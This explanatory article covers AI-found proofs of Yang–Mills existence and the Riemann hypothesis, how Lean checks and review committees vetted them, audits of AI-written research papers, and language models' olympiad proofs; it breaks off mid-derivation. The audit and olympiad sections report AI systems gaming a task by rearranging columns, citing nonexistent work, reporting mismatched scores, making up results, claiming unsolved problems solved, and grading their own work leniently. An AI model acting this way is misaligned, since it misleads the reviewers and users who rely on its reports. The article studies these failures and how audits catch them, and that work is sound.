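On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They, Maynard among them, argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could damage the field. Terence Tao similarly told Metz that an AI that solves problems without teaching anyone is like a machine that lifts weights for you at the gym.

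This complaint is about what the proof is for, and a perfect Lean check would not resolve it. The mismatch between the formal check and the paper makes it more serious, because someone who struggles through all 166 pages may be learning an argument that nobody has verified.

On 21 September OpenAI announced an independent advisory group to help it review and share mathematical results. Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' statement, joined the group. It could improve how OpenAI presents its proofs, but OpenAI said the group would not advise on how fast it pursues new ones. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, Kevin Buzzard was still complaining that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

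Clay's procedure is much slower. On 11 September the institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules do not let it consider a solution until at least two years after a qualifying outlet publishes it, and mathematicians must also have broadly accepted it by then. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

Waiting two years adds little to a Lean check of the theorem, except time for people to examine the formal statement and the software. The written proof could benefit much more from the wait. Gómez-Serrano thinks the paper could help the field after "some serious re-writing", and mathematicians who rewrite a proof have to work out why each step holds.

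### The unforced case

OpenAI's theorem left open whether a fluid can break down with no outside force. On 20 November, the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. This would be a stronger result, because the equations could then produce infinite speeds without a specially chosen force.

The paper came out without a file of numerical data that readers need to check a key step, Hindustan Times reports. The paper says the file will follow. If the data works like a certificate, readers could check the step fairly quickly with the file, but might have to repeat a very large calculation without it.

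As of 21 November, the file was still missing and nobody outside the team had checked the result.

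## The Yang–Mills and Riemann proofs: a chosen committee and an open check

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and proving its existence is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. Less than four weeks later, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. Five physicists reviewed the Yang–Mills proof in private at OpenAI's request. Anyone with a large enough computer could check the Riemann proof, and dozens of people compiled it within a day.

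### What it means for the theory to exist

Predictions from Yang–Mills theory match experiments extremely well, but nobody had proved that the calculations behind them describe a consistent mathematical object. *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem* (Douglas, 2004) gives the prize problem as proving that the theory exists in four dimensions and has a mass gap, meaning its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI did not claim to have proved the mass gap.

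One way to construct the theory starts with a grid of points in a finite box, where every quantity is finite. One then has to prove that the results approach a limit as the grid becomes infinitely fine and the box infinitely large.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a limit exists without learning much about it. For example, every term of the sequence 0.9, 0.1, 0.99, 0.01, 0.999, 0.001 and so on lies between 0 and 1, and a standard theorem guarantees that any such sequence contains a subsequence with a limit. The odd-numbered terms approach 1 and the even-numbered terms approach 0, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer either limit. This kind of proof is called a compactness argument, and it establishes weak existence.

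A limit can also lack a property that everything leading up to it had. For example, if the lightest particle in a box of side L had mass 1/L, the theory would have a mass gap in every finite box but not in infinite space.

The paper accompanying OpenAI's code does not prove that the infinite-volume limit is unique, according to HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, argues that OpenAI has therefore not solved even the existence half of the problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), he cites the official problem description, in which Jaffe and Witten "specifically exclude weak-existence (compactness)" unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit, such as a mass gap and the axioms that any quantum field theory should satisfy.

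Whether the exclusion applies depends on which properties the Lean theorem includes. A commenter on Woit's blog pointed out that the limit could in principle be a theory whose particles never interact. A proof would have to rule that out before anyone could call the result Yang–Mills theory. Edward Witten, who wrote the problem description with Arthur Jaffe, told Mint that the proof is a "very important milestone".

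Witten also cautioned against treating the proof as strong evidence of originality, because it builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Witten believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He knows of no similar starting point for the mass gap.

### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI's model produced a written proof on 9 September, and the company finished the Lean version on 16 October, according to the announcement that Woit quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). OpenAI invited David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to form and lead an independent group. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука reports in *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) that he recruited Jaffe and Michael Douglas of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony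 Brook.

The group kept the 1,147-page written proof private because its members first wanted to be "convinced that it is correct", Hindustan Times reports. On 10 November they declared themselves satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean. They had checked that the formal statement matched the existence half of the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. Lean had checked the steps of the formal proof, but nobody had vouched for the written one.

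#### Why the statement needed experts

*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements unconnected with OpenAI's proof, shows how easily a formal version of this problem can go wrong. Its maintainers warn that their Yang–Mills statement stores a field and its curvature independently, although in the theory the field determines the curvature. Until September 2026, their definition also included a contradictory axiom, so no theory could satisfy it. They have fixed the axiom, but a two-dimensional toy model can satisfy the current statement. Lean could therefore accept a proof of that statement that has nothing to do with four-dimensional physics.

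Two members of Gross's group were well placed to judge what the official problem requires, since Jaffe helped write it and Douglas wrote the 2004 report on its status. Woit still thought the choice of reviewers "very weird", because only Jaffe was an expert on the rigorous construction of such theories. That expertise matters more for following the proof, which the committee did not claim to have done, than for comparing two statements.

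#### The month of secrecy

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which is independent and which OpenAI had announced in September, called for the immediate release of the details. El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* reports that the group has nine members, including Witten, and that OpenAI does not pay them.

About a month after the announcement, the committee published the written proof and further assessments. It defended the delay by saying that OpenAI had brought its members an important and unexpected claim, which they had a responsibility to check before distributing. This would be a good reason for everyone to wait, including OpenAI, but the company had already publicised the claim, so the delay only kept other experts from examining the proof.

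The manuscript also covers two theories that include matter particles, and the review of these is much less advanced. Woit calls the assessments "highly incomplete" in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026). One of the theories is a version of quantum chromodynamics, which describes quarks and gluons. OpenAI had called the other a "unified completion of the Standard Model", but Woit objects that it has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses. If so, OpenAI's description is badly misleading, even if the mathematics is correct.

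Outsiders can now compile the Yang–Mills code, compare its statement with the official problem, and look for places where the written proof and the code differ, as they do for Navier–Stokes. Woit reports that some groups didn't wait for the written proof and were using AI agents to turn the code into their own explanations within hours of its release.

### Alpöge's release

If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes below a given point strays as little as possible from the standard estimate. By 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed by computer that trillions of the zeta function's zeros lie on the predicted line, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. But there are infinitely many zeros, and a single one off the line would disprove the hypothesis.

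Alpöge began working in earnest on the Riemann hypothesis on 6 October, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. He made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining several methods, and a day later he had a proof of a more general version. On 20 November he posted a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

There was no conventional paper to referee. Alpöge wrote in the note that he had steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, but that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. According to Hindustan Times, he added in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He also said the work had produced more than 250,000 pages, which he has not released.

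### The four criteria

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof against four criteria. Kevin Buzzard had set these out on his blog on 12 November, three days before Alpöge's breakthrough, so he could not have chosen them to suit this proof.

#### The statement is correct

The Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib is roughly that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value there and excludes that point from the hypothesis.

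Checking the statement guards against accepting a proof of something easier. Suppose someone proved that every nontrivial zero at a height between 0 and 10 lies on the critical line, and called that the Riemann hypothesis. The result about the zeros would be true, but only because there are none in that range, since the lowest zero above the real axis is at a height of about 14.1.

The definition of the zeta function also has to be right. Loeffler and Stoll developed the theory behind it far enough to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that the sequence 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on contains infinitely many primes. A seriously wrong definition would probably have caused problems long before they reached that proof.

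#### The library compiles

Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library without errors, and all obtained the same raw proof file. This rules out a missing file, a damaged download, or a build that works only on the author's computer. It also means that people who checked the proof file on different machines were checking the same proof.

Lean can report no errors on a broken proof if the build leaves out the file that contains the main theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, an earlier set of guidelines, includes a check for this. Dozens of builds are also not dozens of independent checks, because everyone ran the same code through the same software.

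#### The code proves that statement

Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis correctly, but Alpöge's library doesn't necessarily prove that statement. Somewhere in its 17 million lines, the library could define an easier claim with the same name, or change the meaning of a symbol, so that its last line only appears to prove the hypothesis.

To exclude this, the community wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, so Alpöge's code could not affect the statement's meaning. Two tools, comparator and con-leche, then confirmed that his library proves exactly that statement.

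#### The proof is valid

Several checkers accepted the exported proof, including Lean's official kernel and programs that others had written in different languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in another. But a few months earlier, two checkers had both failed on the false disproof of Collatz.

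Separate kernels would not help if Lean's logic were inconsistent, because every correct kernel would accept false theorems. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, each address this with a formal proof that the checker cannot accept a false theorem if set theory is sound. This leaves less to trust, but the computer still has to run the checker correctly.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of his checks. HeadTopics gives these results from it:

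| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| nanoda | Accepted the proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche | Accepted the proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| lean4lean | Accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only on a second run |

The five modules first hit a limit on the number of steps lean4lean would take, and passed when Sutherland raised it. Hitting the limit is not a warning sign, because it means the program stopped before it finished checking them. Raising the limit allows more steps without changing the rules the program applies.

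Sutherland also checked that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Anyone can add the Riemann hypothesis to a Lean file as an axiom and then prove it in one line. The kernel would accept that proof, because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the axioms.

#### Why the checks used an inert export

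Lean is a general-purpose programming language, so compiling a library can run any code its author put in it. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code in the Lean software or in a proof's source files can "spoil verification, destroy files, etc." Such code could, for example, tamper with the checker or print a false report of success.

The export contains only definitions and proof steps, so a checker on a clean machine can read it without running any of Alpöge's code. De Moura (2025) pointed out in a talk that sceptics can write their own checker.

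Even if malicious code had altered the export while Lean was producing it, the altered file would still have to contain a valid proof of Mathlib's statement. If it did, the hypothesis would be true no matter how the file was produced, just as the factors of a number are correct no matter who supplied them.

### Comparing the two reviews

| | Yang–Mills | Riemann |
|---|---|---|
| Released with the announcement | No code or proof | All the Lean code and a four-page note |
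| Reviewers | Gross and four physicists he recruited | Anyone who wanted to take part |
| Time to a positive verdict | 15 days | 1 day |
| Lines of Lean | About 1 million | About 17 million |
| Full written argument | Released after about a month | Not released |

Openness explains only part of the difference in speed. Mathlib already had a vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so the volunteers' remaining work could be done by computers. Gross's group had to judge a much more complicated statement, and a hundred volunteers with fast machines would not necessarily have done that sooner.

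But the difficulty of the Yang–Mills statement is also a reason to let more people see it. Anyone who doubted a step in the Riemann review could repeat it, so an error could easily have been found. Until 10 November, only five people could have caught an error in the Yang–Mills review. Woit raised his objection about weak existence the day after the code came out. He may be wrong, but it is the sort of objection a reviewer would want to hear before giving a verdict.

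Publishing everything is not enough either. Alpöge and Ethan Sussman have been posting their own work on Yang–Mills theory publicly and say they have a four-dimensional existence proof. Woit describes it as tens of thousands of pages of unchecked "slop". Anyone can read it, but without a formal check few people have a reason to start.

The Riemann release was also less open than the comparison suggests. Alpöge published what readers need to verify the theorem, but not the 250,000 pages that would help them judge how Claude found the proof. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the announcement did not identify which version of Claude he used. Outsiders therefore have only his account of how much he steered the model and how many approaches failed.

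### What the certification leaves undone

James Maynard said he was 98 or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof was correct. But he also said of the Riemann hypothesis, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Almost every mathematician already believed the hypothesis, so merely confirming it changed few minds.

It does have some immediate uses. Many published theorems begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised version, and Alpöge's proof covers the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes the zeta function. One such theorem is about testing whether a number n is prime. Miller's test does a short calculation with n and a smaller number, called a base, and every odd composite number fails for some base. If the generalised hypothesis is true, at least one of those bases is less than

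$$2(\ln n)^2.$$

For a 600-digit number, this means trying at most about 3.8 million bases. Before November, a number that passed all of them was certain to be prime only if the hypothesis was true. Nobody has to understand Alpöge's proof to drop that condition, although the argument that connects the hypothesis to the test still has to be right. (Other tests do not need the hypothesis at all.)

#### Is an unread proof worth having?

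Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Alpöge partly conceded the point four days after the release, writing that the code "is full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up first. Anyone trying to learn the argument now has to do that cleanup.

Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge. He borrowed the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In his view, Alpöge had taken the right book off the shelf and had not claimed to have written it in the traditional sense. The image makes the achievement sound a little too easy, because the library would also hold every wrong proof, and picking out the right one is most of the difficulty. Calegari wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." He agrees with the critics that understanding is the goal,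 but he thinks the release helps people reach it.

The Association for Human Mathematics, a US-based group with 752 members, rejects this way of working altogether. When OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October, the association said, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. It urged mathematicians to stop working with the company and return to a science centred on human understanding. Its view of what mathematics is for is coherent, but it gives no reason to doubt a certified theorem.

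Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in August, proving 30,300 intermediate theorems and using 29,500 of them. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard as saying that we learned nothing about mathematics from the result. Mathematicians already had a proof they understood, so the formal version gave them more certainty but no new ideas. With the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, they have certainty but still have to find the ideas, which are probably somewhere in the code.

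#### Digesting the proof

Somebody now has to find the main ideas, discard what the proof doesn't need, and explain the rest. Terence Tao calls this "proof digestion". Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft explanation of the methods, and Alpöge has promised to write the argument out properly.

This work will show whether the proof contains the new ideas mathematicians hoped for. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March that people prize problems like this one partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing kinds. Alpöge thinks the hypothesis "should be easy" and expects most of his argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. The Lean check cannot settle which view is closer to the truth, because the kernel checks profound and routine steps in the same way.

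A second proof may help. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had written it without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. They are still working through it. They know from the certification that Masullo's conclusion is true, but that is very little evidence that his argument is valid. It might even make the draft harder to referee well, since people tend to read less suspiciously when they already know the conclusion is right.

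#### Clay's acceptance

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as "Unsolved" on 22 November. The institute waits two years after a solution appears in a qualifying publication before considering it, and an archive of Lean files linked from a personal website probably does not qualify. If it doesn't, the two years have not begun, and the institute could not consider the proof before the end of 2028.

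The Yang–Mills problem requires a proof of a mass gap as well as existence, so existence alone cannot win the prize, however the argument about weak existence turns out. Witten guessed, "at the risk of possibly sounding foolish", that a proof of the mass gap is still "pretty far off".

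## Research papers written by AI systems: what reviewers and reruns catch

A proof assistant can check a proof that nobody has read, but it can't check the experiments that most research papers report. Somebody has to rerun the code, read the argument, or both. Since 2024, several groups have built AI systems that write whole papers, mostly in computer science, where the experiments run entirely on a computer. These experiments are fairly easy to rerun, so the papers are a good way to find out which errors a rerun catches.

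### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, announced its AI Scientist in autumn 2024 and said the system could produce a paper for about $15. An outside evaluation, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), called the claims bold and the results mixed, and warned that most readers of Sakana's material would think the system was fully functional. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that the first version relied on human-written code templates and often ran short-sighted experiments. The second version writes its code from scratch.

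Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe automating research in four phases. A language model first proposes ideas and searches a database of papers to discard any too close to existing work. It then writes and runs experiments as a tree search, trying several versions of the code, keeping the best and branching from it. Next, it fills in a blank conference template section by section and looks for citations. Finally, an "Automated Reviewer" writes five reviews of the paper and makes a decision based on them.

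In 2025 the team tested the second version at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. With the organisers' consent, they submitted three papers that nobody had edited. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* gives the scores:

| Subject of the paper | Reviewers' scores | Average |
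|---|---|---|
| A training method meant to help neural networks generalise | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 |
| Pest detection | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 |
| Mislabelled training data | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |

Only the first of the three papers scored above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold. It reported that the training method had not worked, which suited a workshop about negative results. The team had agreed in advance to withdraw all three papers. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the first, but Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that they never carried out the final review, in which they could have rejected it.

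The team also reviewed the three papers and decided that none was good enough for the main conference. They found what they called embarrassing citation errors. In one, the system credited the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of the 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. Lu and colleagues list more serious faults in the system's output generally, including code that implements the main idea incorrectly and experiments without enough rigour. *Nature*'s referees accepted their own paper about the AI Scientist, which appeared in March 2026.

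### What the workshop result is worth

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Jodi Schneider of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into such a workshop, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*.

Suppose a good system writes papers that each have a 70% chance of acceptance, and a weak one writes papers that each have a 30% chance. The chance of getting at least one of three papers accepted is 97% for the good system and 66% for the weak one, so hearing only that an AI paper had been accepted would multiply the odds that the system is good by about 1.5. But Sakana AI reported all three outcomes, and only one was an acceptance. The chance of exactly one acceptance is 19% for the good system and 44% for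 the weak one, so the full result favors the weak system by a factor of 2.3.

A less open developer could make extra attempts cheaply and announce only the acceptances. Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, estimated that the successful paper cost about $140.

People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage and chose which papers to submit. One of their criteria was whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors, so the workshop's reviewers saw only papers that had already passed a check most reviewers don't do. The result is decent evidence that the system can sometimes write a passable workshop paper, but it doesn't show how often the system does so without help.

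### Google's audit of 75 papers

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how often AI-written papers fail checks of a more mechanical kind. They tested five systems, including their own, also called ScientistOne. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as sending data cheaply between cloud regions. All five used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

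The audit consists of four checks:

1. *Score.* A language model finds the main score in the paper, and the auditors compare it with the score from rerunning the submitted code.
2. *Task.* Language models read the code and vote on whether it solves the problem or breaks the rules.
3. *References.* Software looks up each reference in several databases, and a language model helps with near matches.
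4. *Method.* Language models compare the paper's description of the method with the code and vote on whether they match.

The second and fourth checks depend on a language model's judgement. In the others, the model mostly finds and matches text. People confirmed every failure that the first three checks reported, but reviewed only a sample of the verdicts on the method.

Some programs give slightly different scores each time, so the auditors ran each one five times and allowed a difference of up to

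$$\max\left(1\%,\ \frac{3\sigma}{|\bar{s}|}\right),$$

where s̄ is the average score and σ the standard deviation. For an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is 1%. If the standard deviation is 1, it rises to 3%. The auditors left one of the five problems out of this check because its score depends on the speed of the hardware.

The failures were:

| System | Score did not match | Broke the task's rules | References not found | Method did not match code |
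|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 10 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 7 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 1 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 10 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 3 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 3 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 0 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 1 of 15 |

Some failures don't involve a false claim. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed in the rerun because helper files were missing, and its three missing references all cite the same real paper by an informal title. The AI Scientist-v2 failed the task and method checks largely because its design doesn't match Google's problems, so Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the other systems on those two checks.

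Other failures are much worse. The AI Scientist-v2 once reported a score of 25.39 from a different experiment, while the program it submitted scored 22.79. An AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of about 1.5 million on a scale from 0 to 1. The system had invented its own measure and used it throughout, so the paper's argument was internally consistent and a reader without the official scoring program could easily have missed the problem.

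Rerunning a program doesn't check whether the paper describes it accurately. Another AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 3,311, and the rerun gave 3,214, just outside the permitted difference. The paper described a fast approximation that avoided running a full simulation, but the code contained no such approximation and ran the full simulation every time. Someone who used the paper to write a new program would have built something quite different.

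#### Google's own results

ScientistOne did best on every check, but its makers also designed the audit. The system takes its references from a scholarly database that the audit also searches, so a perfect score on the reference check is close to guaranteed. Using the database is still a worthwhile improvement, since about a fifth of the time DeepScientist's papers cite work that does not exist. But the reference check does not cover whether a cited paper supports the claim.

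ScientistOne failed the method check once, with a paper that described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model. The code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. Google's announcement of the work, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), gives "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" as an example of what the rival systems claimed. A rival may have used the phrase too, but the technical paper attributes it only to Google's system.

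None of the four checks covers a paper's conclusions. Meng and colleagues write that all the systems matched or beat human experts on all five problems, but their table shows that AI-Researcher did worse on the cloud problem, where its solution costs 734 and the human one costs 626. Rerunning every program would confirm both numbers but would not reveal the mistake.

### Two papers with reproducible results

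Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked specialists to judge research done by AI agents. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not have found the answers online. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. An author of each original paper, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper as a conference submission.

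The agents did all the engineering, which included running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, gave them an extra day and asked for clearer writing. The engineering went better than expected. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about it beforehand had predicted that an agent would get stuck on errors it could not fix.

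Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

#### The personality paper

One question was whether adjusting a language model's weights, the numbers set in training, can control its personality. The agent trained models to be more formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute objected that these traits looked hand-picked and that the agent's results did not extend to a larger set of ten traits.

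He also thought the main measurement might be circular. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then counted words typical of that trait in the model's answers. If the trait is cheerfulness and the training text often contains the word "delighted", the model will probably use that word more, whether or not its answers are otherwise more cheerful. Another run would give the same count, so finding the problem requires asking what the count measures.

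#### The alarm paper

The other question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. Such a model can become less accurate without warning when new data differs from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm for this based on signals from inside the model. It tried several, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this inference a "proof by example".

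The agent mentions six signals in its final review. If one in ten possible signals would work and the agent picked six at random, all six would fail about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Nguyen agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried do not work, but he objected to the conclusion about all the others.

The paper recommended a different alarm, which Nguyen thought was either an existing method or part of one. The alarm's score on a standard measure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.76 on artificial changes in the data to 0.60 on real ones.

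#### What a rerun would have missed

Each agent supplied code to reproduce every result in its paper. Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to double-check, caught each one. A rerun would therefore probably have confirmed the numbers in both papers but would not have revealed the reasons for rejecting them. Comparing the text with the code might have answered one of Nguyen's questions, because the main text and the appendix described different rules for raising the alarm.

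The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But the objections are specific, and the team published the full reviews, so other specialists can judge them. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on the alarm question had most of the same problems. However, the study covered only two questions, and both companies have since released stronger models.

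### How often reviewers notice errors

Ordinary reviewers rarely rerun the code and have not spent months on the question, so they probably catch fewer false numbers than a rerun does and fewer bad designs than a specialist does. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line, so they check only part of a paper, much as the referees of the Kepler conjecture proof did.

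Reviewers also often disagree with each other. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence even that another committee would accept the paper.

Lu and colleagues report that their Automated Reviewer predicts a conference's decisions about as well as people do. By one overall measure, which averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, both score 66%. But they make opposite mistakes:

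| Reviewer | Accepts, of papers the conference accepted | Accepts, of papers the conference rejected | Effect of acceptance on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (NeurIPS, 2021) | 48% | 17% | × 2.8 |
| Automated Reviewer (ICLR, 2025) | 83% | 52% | × 1.6 |

The Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that the conference rejected, so its approval is weaker evidence of a paper's quality than a human reviewer's. The comparison is rough because the two rows come from different conferences. It also measures agreement with earlier decisions, and a reviewer could agree with all of them and still miss every error that the first reviewers missed.

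#### One error in three papers

A more direct way to measure detection would be to plant a known error in several papers and count how many reviewers find it. Google's audit includes a small accidental test of this kind. Three systems, AI-Researcher, DeepScientist and ScientistOne, independently found that they could raise their scores on a database problem by rearranging columns instead of solving it as intended. Five AI judges read each program. At least three flagged AI-Researcher's, two flagged DeepScientist's and one flagged ScientistOne's. The audit required a majority, so it recorded a violation only for AI-Researcher.

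A majority vote makes detection worse when each judge usually misses the error. If each of five judges independently has a 40% chance of noticing it, a majority will notice it only 32% of the time, but at least one will notice it 92% of the time. Having a person look at every paper that at least one judge flags would catch many more errors, but it would also produce more false alarms. In this audit, a person would have had to look at only five more papers from the four systems other than the AI Scientist-v2.

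The judges were probably not independent, though, because they all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that wrote the papers and the code. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which describes another system for checking AI-produced research, recommends having a different model or a person repeat a sample of such an audit.

#### Finding a fault and acting on it

AI reviewers can find serious faults. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewing tool rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds and raised many of the specialists' objections. It called the personality traits "hand-picked" and noted that six failed signals did not rule out others. But it listed these objections among many minor ones, and the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The agents also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer's recommendations to accept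 some early drafts.

Even the consistent rejections are hard to interpret, because both papers were bad and a tool that rejects everything would have done just as well. Testing whether the tool can recognise good work would require giving it good papers too.

Developers are also automating the comparison between papers and code. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, a tool that reads and runs an AI-written paper's code to look for claims the code does not support. Tools like this could spare specialists much of the tedious work, but they would not have flagged the circular measurement in the personality paper, because its code counted exactly the words described in the paper.

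## Competition mathematics: right answers with wrong arguments

Some mathematics competitions ask only for an answer, such as the number students write for each problem in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). In the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), students write full proofs for six problems, and graders give each proof up to seven points, for a maximum of 42. Researchers have tested language models on both kinds of problem, so they can measure how often a right answer comes with a sound argument.

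### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

By early 2025 the leading models were doing about as well as top students in competitions where each answer is just a number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the six problems from that year's USAMO. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experts graded each proof.

A version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average, 12.6 points out of 42, but it came out two months after the problems, so its training data may have included solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out before the problems were public, averaged 10.3. Seven of the 11 models averaged 2.0 or less.

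The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas students usually know when they have failed. This is more alarming than the low scores themselves, since the problems were hard. The models made unjustified steps, called crucial steps trivial, and assumed that a pattern in a few small cases would continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro also cited theorems that the graders could not find.

Training on final answers may have caused some of this. Problem 5 asks for which positive whole numbers k the expression

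$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{n}{i}^k$$

is a whole number for every positive whole number n. When n = 2, it is 4/3 for k = 1 and 2 for k = 2, so k = 1 fails. The full answer is every even k. A model called QwQ correctly deduced that all even numbers work, then gave its final answer as just 2. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single answer in a box.

Language models also graded the proofs, using a marking scheme and a correct solution for comparison. Human graders gave o3-mini's proofs an average of 0.9 points, but o3-mini itself gave them 19.5. Scores from another model, o4-mini, were closer to the human graders' but favoured solutions by models from OpenAI, which also made o4-mini.

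### Guessing the constant in an inequality

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, graded both the answers and the arguments in language models' solutions to the same problems. Their test, IneqMath, has 200 new problems by olympiad medallists. Each problem asks either for the best constant in an inequality or for the correct sign between two expressions. One automatic grader checks the answer, and four others each check the steps for one kind of fault: generalising from test values, leaving logical gaps, rounding improperly or miscalculating.

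One of their examples concerns the smallest value, for positive a, b and c, of

$$\frac{a^2}{(b+c)^2}+\frac{b}{c+a}+\frac{c^2}{(a+b)^2}.$$

The expression equals 1 when a = b = c and 2 when a = 0 and b = c = 1. The solution concludes from these two cases that the expression is always at least 1.

That is correct, but two test values can't prove it. A proof takes only a few lines. Since (x − ½)² is never negative, x² is at least x − ¼ for every x. Using this with x = a/(b + c), and again with x = c/(a + b), shows that the expression is at least

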